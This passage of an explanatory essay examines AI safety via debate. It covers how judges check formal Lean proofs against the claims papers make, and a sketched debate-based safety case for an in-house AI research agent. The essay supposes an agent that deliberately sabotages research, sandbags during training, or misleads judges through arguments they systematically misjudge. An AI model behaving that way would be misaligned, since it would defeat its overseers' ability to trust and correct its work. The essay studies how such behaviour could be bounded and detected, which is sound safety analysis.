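A judge must also check that the formal statement matches the claim under discussion. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to the Xena post, 290 results have code, and in about 38 of them (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a debater could easily mislead a judge by saying that the paper "comes with a Lean proof".

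Someone also has to run the checker, which can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the post's author to look at the 13 million lines described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores. A judge without such a machine has to trust someone else's report that the proof passed.

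### The debate safety case where answers are hard to demonstrate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research on AI inside a company. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, sends back a paper, and then starts afresh after a reset. The developer would have to defend four claims:

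1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share small while the agent is in use.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, and they exclude questions that involve value judgements. The argument therefore doesn't extend to value and policy choices, which may have no correct answer. It does cover research plans, but these rate poorly on three of the four conditions, which mainly makes the second claim harder to support.

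The support for that claim depends on an imaginary procedure, far too large to carry out, in which people would judge every argument and counterargument. The developer has to show that debate reaches nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are usually true. Better debate rules could help with both. For example, Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block the kinds of claim that people are likely to misjudge. But if nobody can express the reason for preferring one research plan in an argument, the imaginary procedure won't take it into account either. The developer would then have to exclude such questions or settle them by experiment.

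The developer also needs to know how often the judges are systematically wrong. Where answers are checkable, the developer can compare verdicts with the truth, but Buhl and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other questions. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 1%, the developer would have to check 299 randomly chosen answers directly and find no errors. Each research task in the sketch would take a person 5 to 15 days, so redoing 299 of them would take 6 to 18 years of work. Even then, two competent researchers might disagree about which answers were right.

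An uncertain error rate also undermines the fourth claim. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a session and would need 30 bad ones to sabotage the research. At an error rate of 1%, the expected number of errors is 10, and if errors occur independently, the chance of 30 or more is less than one in a million. If the developer can show only that the rate is below 5%, the expected number could be as high as 50. Errors may also cluster. An agent that makes almost no mistakes in 99 sessions could make many in the hundredth and still have a low average.

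Buhl and colleagues would subject each finished paper to several debates and use it only if it passed them all. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each debate independently, it would have about a 0.03% chance of passing five. But if one false paper in ten exploits a mistake that the judge makes every time, at least 10% of false papers will pass, however many debates the developer holds. Such mistakes are more likely when the judge has no demonstration to check.

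The prover-estimator method that the sketch relies on gives no answer when an argument is too fragile. If this happens with most questions about research plans, the method won't be much use for research. The company would then be tempted to act on the agent's advice anyway, and the safety case would not cover that.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases, including this one, from the standpoint of industries that have long used safety cases. It argues that the alignment cases rarely pay enough attention to how hazards and harms could arise over a system's whole life. This criticism applies especially to weakly demonstrable work. For example, an agent's bad advice about which line of safety research to abandon may do damage years after the debate about it and the reset of the data centre.

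Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can currently make a strong safety argument from their sketch. They also have no way to guarantee that an agent isn't deliberately holding back during training, which the first claim requires. They suggest combining debate with independent evidence, such as tests of the system's behaviour and studies of its internal workings. To assess a claim about a model's own aims, the judge would have to rely mostly on that evidence, because the debaters have little else to show.
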